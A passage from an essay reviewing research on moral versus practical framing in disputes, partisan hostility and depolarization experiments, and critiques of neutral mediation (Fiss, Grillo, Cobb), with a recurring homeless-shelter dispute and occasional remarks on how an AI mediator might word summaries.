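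| Moral conviction | 0.16 to 0.55 higher | 0.10 to 0.20 lower |
| Compromise in a bargaining game (third experiment only) | 0.16 lower | 0.06 lower, not significant |

The two kinds of message were about equally persuasive but had opposite effects on moral conviction. The drop after the cost message was only marginally significant in the first experiment (0.10) and clearer in the second (0.15) and third (0.20). This is some evidence for Greene's hope that changing the words will change the thinking. But the effect is small, and the participants read someone else's words, whereas Greene wanted people to change their own.

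Kodapanakkal and colleagues adapted the bargaining game from research on political negotiation by Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020), which they also cite for the finding that people with strong moral convictions compromise less. Each participant learned that she would be paired with someone who held the opposite opinion. She then chose one of six policies, from using the hiring algorithm fully to not using it at all. The pair reached a deal only if both chose the same policy. The study measured compromise as the share of the possible payoff that the participant's choice would give her opponent, from none to all.

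People who had read the moral message offered their opponents less than people who had read the neutral description, while people who had read the cost message offered about as much as the neutral group. So practical wording did not raise compromise above the neutral level. It is also uncertain whether practical wording led to more compromise than moral wording in this game, because the two effects differ by only 0.10 and the published comparisons set each message only against the neutral text.

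Kodapanakkal and colleagues also asked participants about two imaginary politicians who shared their opinion, one willing to make concessions and one not. Participants who read the moral message found the unyielding politician more attractive than did those who read the neutral description (d = 0.22) or the cost message (d = 0.16). But the cost message didn't make the politician who would negotiate any more attractive than the neutral description did. The answers about two imaginary managers were similar. Participants who read the cost message were more willing to work with the manager who would negotiate than those who read the moral message, but no more willing than those who read the neutral description.

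Moral conviction fell but compromise didn't rise, which is puzzling. The experiment may have been too small to detect an increase. If the correlation between conviction and refusing to compromise is 0.3, a drop of 0.20 in conviction should raise compromise by only about 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06, and the researchers had planned their sample to detect effects of 0.20. Alternatively, the cost message also made people's opinions more extreme (d = 0.44) and more certain (0.20), which may have cancelled the effect of lower conviction, since extremity was one of the two things that predicted refusal in Ryan's study. If so, a mediator who uses practical language without arguing for a side might do better than the cost message, but none of these experiments tested that.

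The neutral description did as well as the cost argument on every measure of compromise, and it did not change people's moral convictions. These results give a mediator good reason not to add moral arguments, but less reason to replace the ones the parties already have.

### What changes when conviction falls

Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran exploratory analyses to explain these changes. The moral messages made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral description did, and disgust was associated with stronger conviction in both experiments that measured it. The cost message didn't reduce anger or disgust below the neutral level. It made people think about money, and those who thought more about money had weaker moral convictions. Practical wording in these experiments therefore seems to have shifted people's attention more than it calmed them.

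Whether it is harmless to shift a dispute from moral to practical concerns depends on whether the moral complaint was sound. If a hiring algorithm really discriminates, someone who opposes it only because it is expensive has no reason to object once the price falls, even though it is still unfair. Similarly, a backer who comes to support the shelter mainly because it would save the hospital money could lose interest if it didn't. A mediator who had encouraged her to think about it that way would have made her support easier to negotiate but also easier to lose.

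Participants in the 2022 experiments could see that they were reading an argument against a technology, but they couldn't tell from the cost message that it might also weaken their sense that the question was a moral one. An AI mediator that used practical wording to have this effect would be changing something about the parties that they hadn't asked it to change, which is a reason to tell them.

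A short restatement might not have this effect. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Van Zant and Moore (2015) in which moral, ambiguous and practical wording made no difference to moral conviction, and suggest that its messages were too brief. A mediator usually restates an accusation in a sentence or two, which is closer to those messages than to several paragraphs on the price of software. Mediators do repeat themselves over many meetings, and repetition might have a cumulative effect. The 2022 study did not test this, because participants read their messages only once.

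### Which wording reaches people with strong convictions

In the 2022 experiments, the two kinds of argument were about equally persuasive on average, but this may not hold for the people a mediator worries about most. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) gave people moral or nonmoral arguments against their opinions. The moral argument did better relative to the nonmoral one the more people had based their opinions on moral concerns. Among people whose opinions had less of a moral basis, the nonmoral argument did better.

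This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to change minds. A shelter supporter who talks to a morally committed parent about bus routes and budgets may get nowhere. The parent may listen if the supporter argues instead that it is wrong to leave children sleeping in cars, but the 2022 evidence suggests the parent could come away more morally convinced and less willing to bargain over the details. That may not matter if the parent now supports the shelter. If the parent is only partly persuaded, both of them may now think compromise is wrong.

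A mediator can avoid some of this because her job isn't to change minds. But she needs each party to take the other's concerns seriously, and Luttrell and colleagues' result suggests that the most committed people may not listen to purely practical language. Ginges and colleagues found a similar but much worse failure among settlers and refugees.

The two literatures can also seem to conflict, because thinking about money weakened moral conviction in the 2022 study, while offers of money hardened people's positions in the West Bank and Gaza. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite a similar weakening in Bastian and colleagues (2015), where economic considerations reduced the influence of moral conviction on whether people accepted mining. The most likely explanation is that the participants differed. Before reading any argument, the 2022 participants rated their moral conviction at 4.65 to 5 on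 a seven-point scale, so they saw surveillance and hiring algorithms as partly moral matters. Nobody had asked them whether they would refuse every possible benefit, and probably few would have. The messages also told them what a technology would cost, but didn't offer to pay them for giving up a principle.

### Priming belief in moral truth

Other psychologists have tried to change what people believe about morality in general. Greene predicted that people would get along better if they stopped believing in moral facts, but the experiments have instead mostly measured whether people behave well.

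Young and Durwin (2013), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, had a street canvasser ask passers-by a leading question before requesting a donation to a children's charity. For some, the question suggested that certain things are right or wrong everywhere (moral realism), and for others, that morals come from culture and have no absolute answers. Those who heard the realist question were about twice as likely to donate as either those who heard the other question or a control group, so the realist question seems to have encouraged giving more than the other question discouraged it.

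Rai and Holyoak (2013), in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, found that people who read an argument for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who read an argument for absolute moral standards. Moral relativism is the view that right and wrong depend on a person's culture or outlook.

Many well-known experiments with brief primes like these failed when other laboratories repeated them with larger samples, so these two results should be treated with caution. If they are right, they give mediators a reason not to announce that there is no right answer to what the town owes anyone. Parties to a negotiation have to be honest about their priorities and keep their promises, and such a remark could make them slightly more willing to cheat. But most interest reframing involves no such announcement, so these experiments bear on it only indirectly.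 Giving and cheating are also poor measures of willingness to compromise, since a person could become less generous to strangers and still be easier to bargain with.

### Readers of a message and parties to a quarrel

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading alone about a subject they had not chosen. Kodapanakkal and colleagues warn that new technologies may not be political in the way abortion or immigration is, and that people think about them less often. An opinion formed last week from a neutral paragraph should be easier to change than one a person has defended in public for months.

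The participants also had no history with their opponents. In the bargaining game, each person faced a stranger who held the opposite view of a hiring algorithm, and the two exchanged no messages. The parents and the shelter's backers, by contrast, have bitterly insulted each other, and each side wants, in part, for the other to take the insults back. Weakening a parent's moral conviction about the site would not necessarily weaken her belief that the backers despise her.

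The 2022 messages gave people new arguments, whereas interest reframing changes a person's own accusation in front of her opponents. Unlike someone reading an online message, she can object that she never said that. If she has said that the council is gambling with her child's life and the mediator tells her that she "wants a safer crossing", she may feel that nobody listened, and her conviction could rise instead of falling.

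The experiments also tested one-way messages from a persuader to a reader, which succeeded if the reader moved towards the persuader's view. A mediator has two audiences, and wording that helps with one may alienate the other. The backers may see a restatement that makes the parent feel understood as a cover for prejudice, and the parent may feel dismissed by a phrase that softens the backers' stance. None of these experiments measured how a second party interpreted the message.

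A better experiment would recruit pairs of people who already disagree about something that affects them both. An AI mediator could pass one person's complaint to the other in its original words, in calmer words that keep the moral charge, or as a practical need. The researchers would then record whether the pair agreed on anything, whether each person thought the mediator had represented them accurately, and what the two thought of each other a month later. The calmer moral version would matter most, because research on anger in value conflicts suggests that it might achieve much of what interest reframing is meant to achieve. The 2022 experiments had no message like it, since their moral messages were written to persuade and made people angrier.

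## Surveys and trials on hostility between opponents

A parent may wrongly believe that the shelter's backers despise her or don't care whether children get hurt. A mediator can correct that belief and leave open the moral question of what the town owes people with nowhere to sleep. Most research on such beliefs concerns American Democrats and Republicans and is part of the study of affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing group, not how far apart the two groups' opinions are.

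### How many people think their opponents immoral

In a Pew survey reported in AllSides' *As Partisan Hostility Grows, Signs of Frustration With the Two-Party System* (2022), 72% of Republicans considered Democrats more immoral than other Americans, and 63% of Democrats thought the same of Republicans. In 2016, the figures were 47% and 35%.

Some newer surveys cover particular moral failings, or parties and leaders instead of voters. YouGov questioned 1,107 American citizens around New Year 2026, and 82% of Democratic women and 64% of Democratic men called white supremacy a major problem among members of the Republican Party. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of Americans thought the Republican Party governed ethically and honestly, and 42% thought the Democratic Party did. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), 90% of Democrats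 agreed that President Trump is a potentially dangerous dictator. Someone can think that of a president without thinking his voters are wicked, so these figures can't be used to update the ones from 2022.

Calling opponents "more immoral than other Americans" is also milder than calling them "evil". *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found that partisans doubt each other's intelligence even more than each other's morals. A parent may likewise think the backers are naive about crime, and telling her that they mean well would not change that.

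Surveys of this kind count accusations but don't show how many are true. *The dual nature of partisan prejudice* cites evidence that people often exaggerate how much the two sides disagree, but also that the moral views of liberals and conservatives reliably differ. To measure how far people misjudge their opponents, researchers have to compare each side's beliefs about the other with what the other reports about itself.

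### Love for one's own side, hate for the other

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 Americans why a political party gets into conflict with its rival. Some answered about their own party and others about the opposing one. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own party higher on love for its members (4.47) than on hate for the other side (3.63), but rated the opposing party higher on hate (4.56) than on love (3.53). "Love" meant empathy, compassion and kindness, and the hate score included mere dislike and indifference.

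Only 19% of these participants were Republicans, so the averages mostly reflect Democrats' views. Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians allow a better comparison. Both groups answered questions about why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

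| Whose motives | Who answered | Love of their own side | Hate of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis' | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis' | Palestinians | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians' | Israelis | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Israelis and Palestinians almost exactly agreed about how much Palestinians were motivated by hate, but Palestinians rated love as a motive for their own side more than a full point higher than Israelis did. The two groups disagreed much more about how much Israelis were motivated by hate than about how much they were motivated by love. We can't tell from these answers who was right, because people may flatter themselves or not know their own motives. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, not necessarily an error.

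A mediator who told the Israelis in this survey that Palestinians didn't hate them would have contradicted what the Palestinians said about themselves. She could truthfully have said that love for their own people mattered to the Palestinians at least as much as hatred did. In the shelter dispute, she might find that some parents dislike homeless people and also fear for their children. She can tell the shelter's backers about the fear without denying the dislike.

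In another survey of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hate than love behind Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate and less likely to think an agreement could benefit both sides. The correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.21), and opposing a deal may itself lead people to think worse of the other side. Fear may also make people judge their opponents more harshly. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, participants who felt more threatened by the other group rated its motives as worse, but did not rate their own group's motives differently. If the threat causes the harsh judgement, a night guard at the shelter might improve the parents' opinion of the backers as well as making the street safer.

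### Paying people to be accurate

Waytz and colleagues tested whether people could judge their opponents more kindly. In a sample of 331 Democrats and Republicans, they offered some participants a possible $12 bonus for accurately judging the other party's motives. Participants without the offer showed the usual pattern, rating the other party's hate (5.27 out of 7) higher than its love (3.89). Those with the offer rated love (4.70) higher than hate (4.35).

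Participants who described their opponents as compassionate for a $12 bonus may not have believed it. The researchers had told them that their answers would be compared with those of the opposing party, and anyone can guess that opponents will describe themselves as compassionate. A parent could win the bonus just by predicting what the backers would say about themselves.

The bonus does seem to have changed some underlying attitudes. People who could earn it were more optimistic that the parties could resolve their differences (3.52 against 3.14 out of 7) and less inclined to think that opponents can never change. But their willingness to negotiate and their expectation of an outcome good for both parties, the results that matter most for a mediator, did not rise significantly.

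### Opponents and obvious wrongs

Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked about acts that almost everyone condemns, including embezzlement, animal abuse, homicide and child pornography. In a survey, 346 Democrats and Republicans condemned an average of 6.60 of seven such acts. They expected the average member of their own party to condemn 6.62 and the average opponent to condemn 5.28.

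So people thought too badly of their opponents, but few thought them completely immoral, since they still expected the average opponent to condemn most of the wrongs on the list. In a larger survey, participants estimated that 23% of opponents and 13% of their own party would find a given wrong acceptable. Both estimates were probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how common rare opinions are. The ten-point gap between the estimates is therefore better evidence of hostility than the 23% figure alone.

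Offering half of the people in the larger survey 50 cents for accurate estimates made no significant difference. The size of the bonus may explain the contrast with the $12 experiment, although Puryear and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger payments had little more effect than small ones. The questions also differed, and it is easier to guess that opponents will call themselves kind than what percentage of them excuse embezzlement.

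Puryear and colleagues then tried correcting the belief. In the largest of these experiments, 810 people expected to solve puzzles with a teammate. Some learned only that the teammate was a political opponent. Others also learned that the opponent condemned six obvious wrongs, and a third group had a teammate who shared their politics. The researchers measured dehumanization by asking, for example, whether the person was rational or lacked self-restraint "like an animal". Dehumanization scores averaged 3.75 for the opponent alone, 2.60 for the opponent who condemned the wrongs, and 2.66 for the political ally, so the correction removed the whole difference between opponent and ally. It also reduced the share of people who asked for a different teammate from 16.7% to 9.8%.

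This is surprising, because learning that an opponent condemns obvious wrongs seems to reveal almost nothing about them. In a pilot study, 80% of people predicted that it would not change what they thought of someone. But in an experiment with 600 people, it lowered dehumanization from 4.13 to 2.99. Learning that the opponent enjoyed the same activities, such as listening to music, can also make them seem familiar, but it lowered dehumanization only to 3.30.

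These corrections worked by telling people something about an opponent's morals, which is evidence that a mediator can reduce contempt without dropping moral language. At the shelter meeting, the mediator could invite each side to begin by saying what it would never accept. A backer might say that it would be wrong to open the building if she thought a child would be hurt. A parent might say that nobody should freeze to death in this town. A mediator who reframed the dispute as a conflict of interests would leave out both statements, because neither is about what the speaker needs.

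But the parent believes that the backers are taking a risk with children that they have no right to take, and hearing them condemn child abuse doesn't answer that. She probably never believed that they approve of hurting children. The correction can make her accusation less sweeping, but the narrower accusation may still be sound. No one in these experiments negotiated over a real disagreement, and the researchers didn't test how long the effects lasted.

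### Exaggerated beliefs about being despised

People also tend to exaggerate how much another political or religious group dislikes their own or regards it as uncivilized. *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of these beliefs among about 2,700 Americans, which Muhammad Ehab Rasul and colleagues published in *Political Psychology*. Those who read or watched the other group's media felt more connected to that group, and those who felt more connected assumed that it viewed them more favourably.

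This was a correlation, and people who already feel comfortable with the other side may be the ones who choose its newspapers, so a mediator shouldn't expect much from giving the parents the backers' newsletter. Experiments give better evidence that correcting these beliefs helps. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, showing people accurate data about what the other party thinks of them has reduced both dehumanization and support for partisan violence. People can also be wrong about who their opponents are. In one survey the paper cites, people guessed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, but the true figure was 2.2%.

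Corrections of this kind need data. A human mediator, or an AI mediator that interviews everyone privately before the meeting, could collect it by asking each person how they see the other side and how they think the other side sees them.

### Twenty-five treatments compared

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu et al., 2024) is the largest comparison of ways to reduce hostility. The team invited ideas from researchers and activists, received 252, and tested 25 on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Most of the 25 were short texts, videos or exercises that people completed alone online.

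The researchers scored each participant from 0 to 100 on three main outcomes. The first was dislike of the other party, which combined participants' feelings with how much of 50 cents they gave to one of its supporters. The other two were support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and support for violence against the other party's supporters. Without any treatment, the averages were 68.1 for dislike, 26.5 for undemocratic practices and 10.8 for violence.

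Dislike was the easiest to change, and 23 of the 25 treatments reduced it. A video in which pairs of British people bond despite their political disagreements lowered it by 10.5 points. A text describing most Democrats and Republicans as an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict lowered it by 10.2 points, and a text stressing their shared identity as Americans lowered it by 9.2. Stressing a shared identity had not helped Harinck and Druckman's negotiators reach better agreements over values. The two findings are compatible because feeling warmer towards an opponent is different from finding a good trade with her.

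The treatment most like interest reframing was a video arguing that economic interests unite most Americans and that the superrich are their common enemy. It reduced dislike by less than 1.8 points, the third-weakest result of the 25, and did not significantly reduce support for undemocratic practices or violence. A text explaining that everyone shares the same moral foundations but applies them differently reduced dislike by 5.1 points.

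This is weak evidence against interest reframing, because the video only loosely resembles what a mediator would do. The video told people that their interests were the same, whereas a mediator usually starts from conflicting interests and looks for a trade. It also shifted the blame to a third group, which a mediator ought to avoid. And participants had no particular dispute to settle, so they could gain nothing practical by thinking about interests. Still, supporters of interest reframing can't cite the successful treatments as evidence for it, because those treatments mostly changed how people saw their opponents and didn't address what people wanted from politics.

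Explaining how opponents came to hold their views had mixed results. Reading about the suffering behind an opponent's position reduced dislike by only 2.1 points, and imagining oneself born into different circumstances reduced it by 1.8. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports more success with an exercise in which people thought about the history that shaped the other side. Asking a parent to tell the room about a frightening incident near her old house may therefore help, but a mediator shouldn't rely on it.

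### Dislike, violence and undemocratic acts

Many researchers had assumed that people who disliked their opponents less would also be less willing to use undemocratic practices or violence against them. Voelkel and colleagues tested this by checking whether the treatments that most reduced dislike also most reduced the other two outcomes. Academics who studied polarization predicted a correlation of 0.46 with both outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The actual correlations were 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence.

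Some treatments improved one outcome and worsened another. The "exhausted majority" text, one of the best at reducing dislike, increased support for undemocratic practices, as did asking people to write about someone they liked in the other party. A video about the collapse of democracies reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3, mainly because of its effect on the most conservative Republicans.

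Correcting false beliefs had more consistent effects. Learning how few of their opponents supported undemocratic actions reduced participants' own support for such actions by 5.8 points and for violence by 1.6. A video of Democrats and Republicans discovering that the other side was less extreme, and dehumanized them less, than they had expected reduced support for undemocratic actions by 2.2 points and for violence by 2.8. A plausible reason is that people excuse breaking the rules when they think the other side is about to break them first. But the correction has to address a belief relevant to the attitude it is meant to change. Telling people that their opponents would not accept disasters, such as many deaths from COVID-19, to win an election reduced dislike but increased support for undemocratic practices.

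In the shelter dispute, a mediator should therefore decide which problem she wants to address. If the parents fear that the backers will open the building whatever the council decides, she should find out whether that is true and tell them what she learns. An evening of sharing stories about their children might make the two sides like each other more without making anyone more willing to accept the vote.

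Treatments that reduced dislike, however, also tended to reduce both opposition to cooperation between the parties (a correlation of 0.60) and willingness to vote for candidates of one's own party who had broken democratic rules (0.56). Opposition to cooperation is the experiment's closest measure of whether people would want to work out a deal.

### How long the effects last

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later. They followed up ten of the treatments that had reduced dislike, including the seven strongest, and six still had a significant effect. On average, the reduction in dislike had shrunk to 32% of its original size. Of the ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence that they retested, only one was still significant.

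In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the effect had gone after one week. These findings are bleaker than those of Voelkel and colleagues but compatible with them, since Voelkel and colleagues mostly followed up their most successful treatments, whose larger effects had more room to shrink.

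Holliday and his co-authors also ran two experiments to test whether more treatment would help. In one, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received the treatment again later. Neither approach made the effects substantially larger or longer-lasting.

In *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), the sociologist Turgut Keskintürk argues that a clever message briefly brings certain thoughts to mind but doesn't change a person's lasting dispositions. He also questions the aim of reducing animosity, since people who disagree about politics because they have different ideas about society are not ill.

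A mediator can make use of a shorter drop in hostility than a national campaign can. A week may be long enough for the parents and the shelter's backers to meet and agree on hours and an entrance. She would do better to correct their beliefs on the day of the meeting than a month before. But the shelter will stay open for years, and an agreement that works only while people feel warmly towards each other will fail at the first complaint about noise. It is also uncomfortable to get a signature during a good mood that the mediator knows will pass. She could reduce that worry by letting both sides take the draft home and confirm it two weeks later.

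Real conversations may have more lasting effects than videos. According to Dartmouth, the researchers consider interventions built on genuine dialogue the most effective, though hard to scale. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that talking to a supporter of another party helped less when the two people disagreed. Part of the benefit may come from being pleasantly surprised that an opponent shares one's opinion. Mediated conversations may therefore help less, since people who need a mediator are unlikely to find that they agree on the matter in dispute.

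### When the hostile belief is accurate

Sometimes opponents do want to hurt each other. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, fans of rival sports clubs and supporters of political parties could keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it in a way that disadvantaged the other. Earlier experiments had suggested that people join conflicts mainly out of love for their own side. This study found that hate also matters, depending on how strong the enmity is, whether the conflict is moral, and whether hurting the other group means harming it or only denying it a benefit. A mediator in a moralized dispute should therefore be slow to assume that accusations of hatred are mistaken.

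Averages can also mislead the mediator about the people in a particular dispute. Suppose that 36 of the shelter's 40 opponents would accept a site three streets away, and the other four want homeless people out of town altogether. The backers are wrong about most of the opponents but right about those four, who may well be the ones who shout at every meeting. Reporting only that "most of them would accept another site" would be accurate, but a backer who has received threats from one of the four would have good reason to feel that the mediator had missed the point, so she should report the four as well.

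A person who has judged an opponent correctly has no false belief to correct, and lowering her hostility could harm her. If she comes to think better of a neighbour who is planning to vandalize the building, for example, she will be less careful to lock it. A kinder view of a party's motives also doesn't settle whether it is to blame for what it has actually done.

One advantage of interest reframing over correcting beliefs here is that people can bargain without thinking well of each other. The backers could agree on opening hours with an opponent who despises the residents, if the terms don't depend on his goodwill. They would want the council to employ the guard, and they would want a written complaints procedure and a penalty for anyone who harasses the residents. A mediator who had persuaded the backers that nobody wished the residents harm might not have thought to ask for the penalty.

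## Cases from human mediation and the problem of false equivalence

People can also grow fond of opponents they will never agree with. Six leaders in the American abortion dispute did so in Boston in the 1990s, and none of them had to describe her convictions as interests.

On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot and killed a receptionist at each of two abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, and wounded five other people. The governor and Boston's cardinal were among those who called for talks between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. The following July, a Boston group called the Public Conversations Project invited three leaders from each side to meet four times in private. They kept meeting for nearly five and a half years, more than 150 hours in all, and kept the meetings secret until they described them in a Boston Globe article, *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble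 and colleagues, 2001).

### The Boston abortion dialogues

The talks aimed to help the women communicate openly, build respect, calm the public rhetoric and make another shooting less likely, not to find common ground or compromise. Each woman agreed to speak only for herself, to avoid interruptions and personal attacks, and to use words that everyone could at least tolerate. The hardest rule was that the women had to stop arguing for their causes. Frances Hogan, a lawyer on the pro-life side, wrote that she still deeply hoped the others would change their minds.

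Even choosing words was difficult. The pro-choice women could hardly listen once someone had called them murderers. The pro-life women reacted the same way to "products of conception", a phrase many people would consider neutral, because it obscured their belief that abortion is killing. The pro-choice women rejected "unborn baby", the pro-life women rejected "fetus", and they settled uneasily on "human fetus". Nicki Nichols Gamble, who ran the Planned Parenthood League of Massachusetts, never agreed to call the other side "prolife" because she thought her own cause was pro-life too. An AI mediator that replaced moral terms with clinical ones would have calmed the pro-choice women but angered the pro-life women.

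Their public language changed within about a year. In a radio interview, Hogan said she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. She kept the moral claim and dropped the insult, which is roughly what one would recommend based on the research on anger in value conflicts. The women also came to trust each other. When a Virginia activist who had praised Salvi's "righteous deed" planned to visit Boston, the three pro-life leaders wrote to tell him he was not welcome, and he stayed away. They also warned Gamble when they thought she might be in physical danger.

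All six became firmer in their views on abortion and concluded that their differences reflected "two world views that are irreconcilable". Laura Chasin, one of the two facilitators, told the National Catholic Reporter that for many people the dispute involves incompatible ideas about what truth is and how to discern it.

The leaders did share one interest, preventing further shootings, and they acted on it together without redescribing the abortion dispute as a conflict of interests. This is good evidence that people can cooperate without giving up moral language. It is weaker evidence that the talks calmed the wider dispute, because the participants wrote the account themselves and the murders alone might have led activists to choose their words more carefully. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons of Boston's secret abortion talks* (2022) credits the talks only with toning the rhetoric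 down "a bit". The six leaders also had no joint decision to make, whereas a town has to approve or reject a shelter before winter.

Before the first meeting, Hogan had worried about a scandal if people concluded that she saw abortion as just another question on which "reasonable people could differ". She feared what critics of mediation call false equivalence, presenting two claims or parties as morally equal when they are not. The facilitators avoided it by not characterizing either position. When the women went public, each side stated its beliefs in its own words.

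### Two complaints about noise

Two cases from the interviews with Dutch mediators, first published as *Mediating Value Conflicts* (Illes, Ellemers and Harinck, 2014), suggest when it helps to look for interests. Both began with a complaint about noisy neighbours.

The first was the quarrel between the Russian and Dutch families. The mediator learned that the Dutch family didn't much mind the noise of visiting relatives if they knew about it in advance, but became furious when they felt their neighbours were "at it again" without telling them. The Russians' promise to give notice worked as a new norm, but it also depended on finding out that the Dutch family needed a warning rather than silence. In return, the Dutch family agreed to speak up when the noise bothered them.

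The second case was the complaint that turned out to be about domestic violence. The man who complained wanted justice for the woman next door. She wanted him to stay out of it, and her husband had no interest in mediation. A mediator who only listed what each of them wanted would accurately record that two of the three wanted nothing to happen, and the list would favour the husband. The wife may also have said what she did because she was afraid of her husband, in which case her stated want is partly a result of the violence.

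The first mediator could address only what the parties wanted because neither family had done anything much worse than the other. In the second case, what one person had done to another mattered more than what anyone wanted.

### The case against neutral framing

Lawyers had made a broader version of this objection long before. In the early 1980s, many American judges and law professors wanted more disputes to end in agreement instead of a trial. Yale law professor Owen Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, compared settling a civil lawsuit to plea bargaining, in which consent is often coerced and justice may not be done. He thought supporters of settlement pictured two neighbours of roughly equal strength, when many lawsuits were between a worker and a large corporation, or a member of a racial minority and a police department.

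Fiss explained how poverty lowers the amount a plaintiff will settle for. A poor plaintiff may not be able to get the information he needs to judge what his case is worth. He may also need the money at once or be unable to pay for a trial. Suppose an injured worker would win $50,000 in court but spend $15,000 to get it. He gains by accepting anything over $35,000, and the employer can work this out and offer $36,000. If his rent is due on Friday, he may accept $20,000. Both sides would have consented, and a mediator could truthfully report that each had got something it needed.

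Fiss admitted that money distorts trials too. But a judge can ask her own questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to contribute, while in bargaining the inequality is accepted as part of the process. He also thought courts exist to give force to public values, so that "parties might settle while leaving justice undone". Settling a school segregation case, for example, might bring peace without racial equality. In *The History of an Idea* (Fiss, 2009), he traced this view to the civil rights movement of the 1960s.

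His argument is strongest where a court could have ruled on who was right. Perhaps no court can say what a town owes people without homes. If so, parties who settle that dispute give up no ruling, though they may still give up a public argument that would have changed people's minds.

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) dealt with parents whom courts ordered to mediate custody disputes. Grillo, a law professor, accepted that mediation could be useful to people who chose it, but objected that compulsory mediation made people speak in a setting they had not chosen and by its rules. Mediators discouraged blame, anger and talk of the past. A woman with good reason to be angry about how her husband had treated her could therefore seem to be the uncooperative one. Tokarz's *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation* describes the article as influential at a time when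 courts across the United States were expanding mediation.

The objection is most widely accepted for domestic violence. Article 48 of the Istanbul Convention, a 2011 European treaty on violence against women, requires states to prohibit compulsory mediation in such cases. The treaty has been in force for the European Union since October 2023 (Kluwer Mediation Blog, *Mandatory Family Mediation Schemes in the Context of the Istanbul Convention*, 2025). The Council of Europe's explanatory report explains that victims "can never enter" such a process on a level equal to the perpetrator's, because violence leaves one person ashamed and helpless and the other feeling powerful. *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases* (Krieger, 2002) adds that compulsory mediation makes abuse a private matter again and reduces the abuser's accountability. But Article 48 does not prohibit mediation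 that both people freely choose, and its drafters did not question the value of mediation in many other disputes.

Some critics see the same danger in mediation generally. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* summarizes the work of the anthropologist Laura Nader, who used the term "coercive harmony" for pressure on people to limit their disputes. In her view, a process aimed above all at agreement can push weaker parties to drop legitimate grievances.

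### How a wrong becomes a need

Suppose a nurse tells a mediator, "My supervisor gives the night shifts to the black nurses, and that's discrimination." The mediator replies that the schedule has been hard on her. He writes down that she needs predictable hours and that the supervisor needs enough staff at night. The nurse and the supervisor agree on a fixed rota for her, and both go home fairly satisfied.

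The mediator hasn't lied, since the nurse does need predictable hours and the wards do need staff. But the nurse had accused someone of breaking a rule, and the flip chart lists only two needs, one for each person. Nobody has found out whether the accusation was true, and if it was, the other black nurses are still working the night shifts.

Sara Cobb, in *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* (1997), looked for changes of this kind in 30 community mediation sessions that researchers had taped and transcribed in 1990. She focused on what she called violence stories, in which a speaker describes a weapon or a wound, the loss of her voice, and her attempts to regain some control. Her definition covers both mental and physical violence. She called a story "domesticated" when the session turned the speaker's claim of a right into a statement of need.

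Cobb's explanation draws on the legal scholar Martha Minow's account of rights. Someone who claims a right appeals to a moral code that she and the other person both live under and that obliges him to act. If she states a need instead, she connects his actions only to her own state of mind. He can meet the need as a kindness or in exchange for something, but he breaks no rule by refusing. Once both people are described as having needs, there is no longer a victim or a victimizer, and what happened becomes a painful conflict that they share and blame on poor communication.

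In about 80% of the sessions that contained a story of violence, mediators domesticated it. The language of rights lasted to the end in only four sessions. Three of the four resulting agreements included an apology, and three of the four sessions involved a restraining order. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a moral claim survives mediation better when someone outside the mediation has already taken it seriously.

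Cobb pointed out that a woman who says "I need for you to stop hitting me" may still be invoking the rule against violence, and that whether she succeeds depends on how the others respond. A filter that checked an AI mediator's summaries for words such as "need" would therefore miss the problem. Designers would have to check whether the summary still shows who did what to whom.

Her study can't show how much harm domestication did. She interpreted the transcripts with a theory that predicted what she found, and she did not measure whether people whose stories disappeared were worse off a year later. Some of them may have wanted a practical arrangement more than a verdict. The study does show that false equivalence can come from ordinary, well-meant mediation in which every statement is true.

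### What defenders of mediation reply

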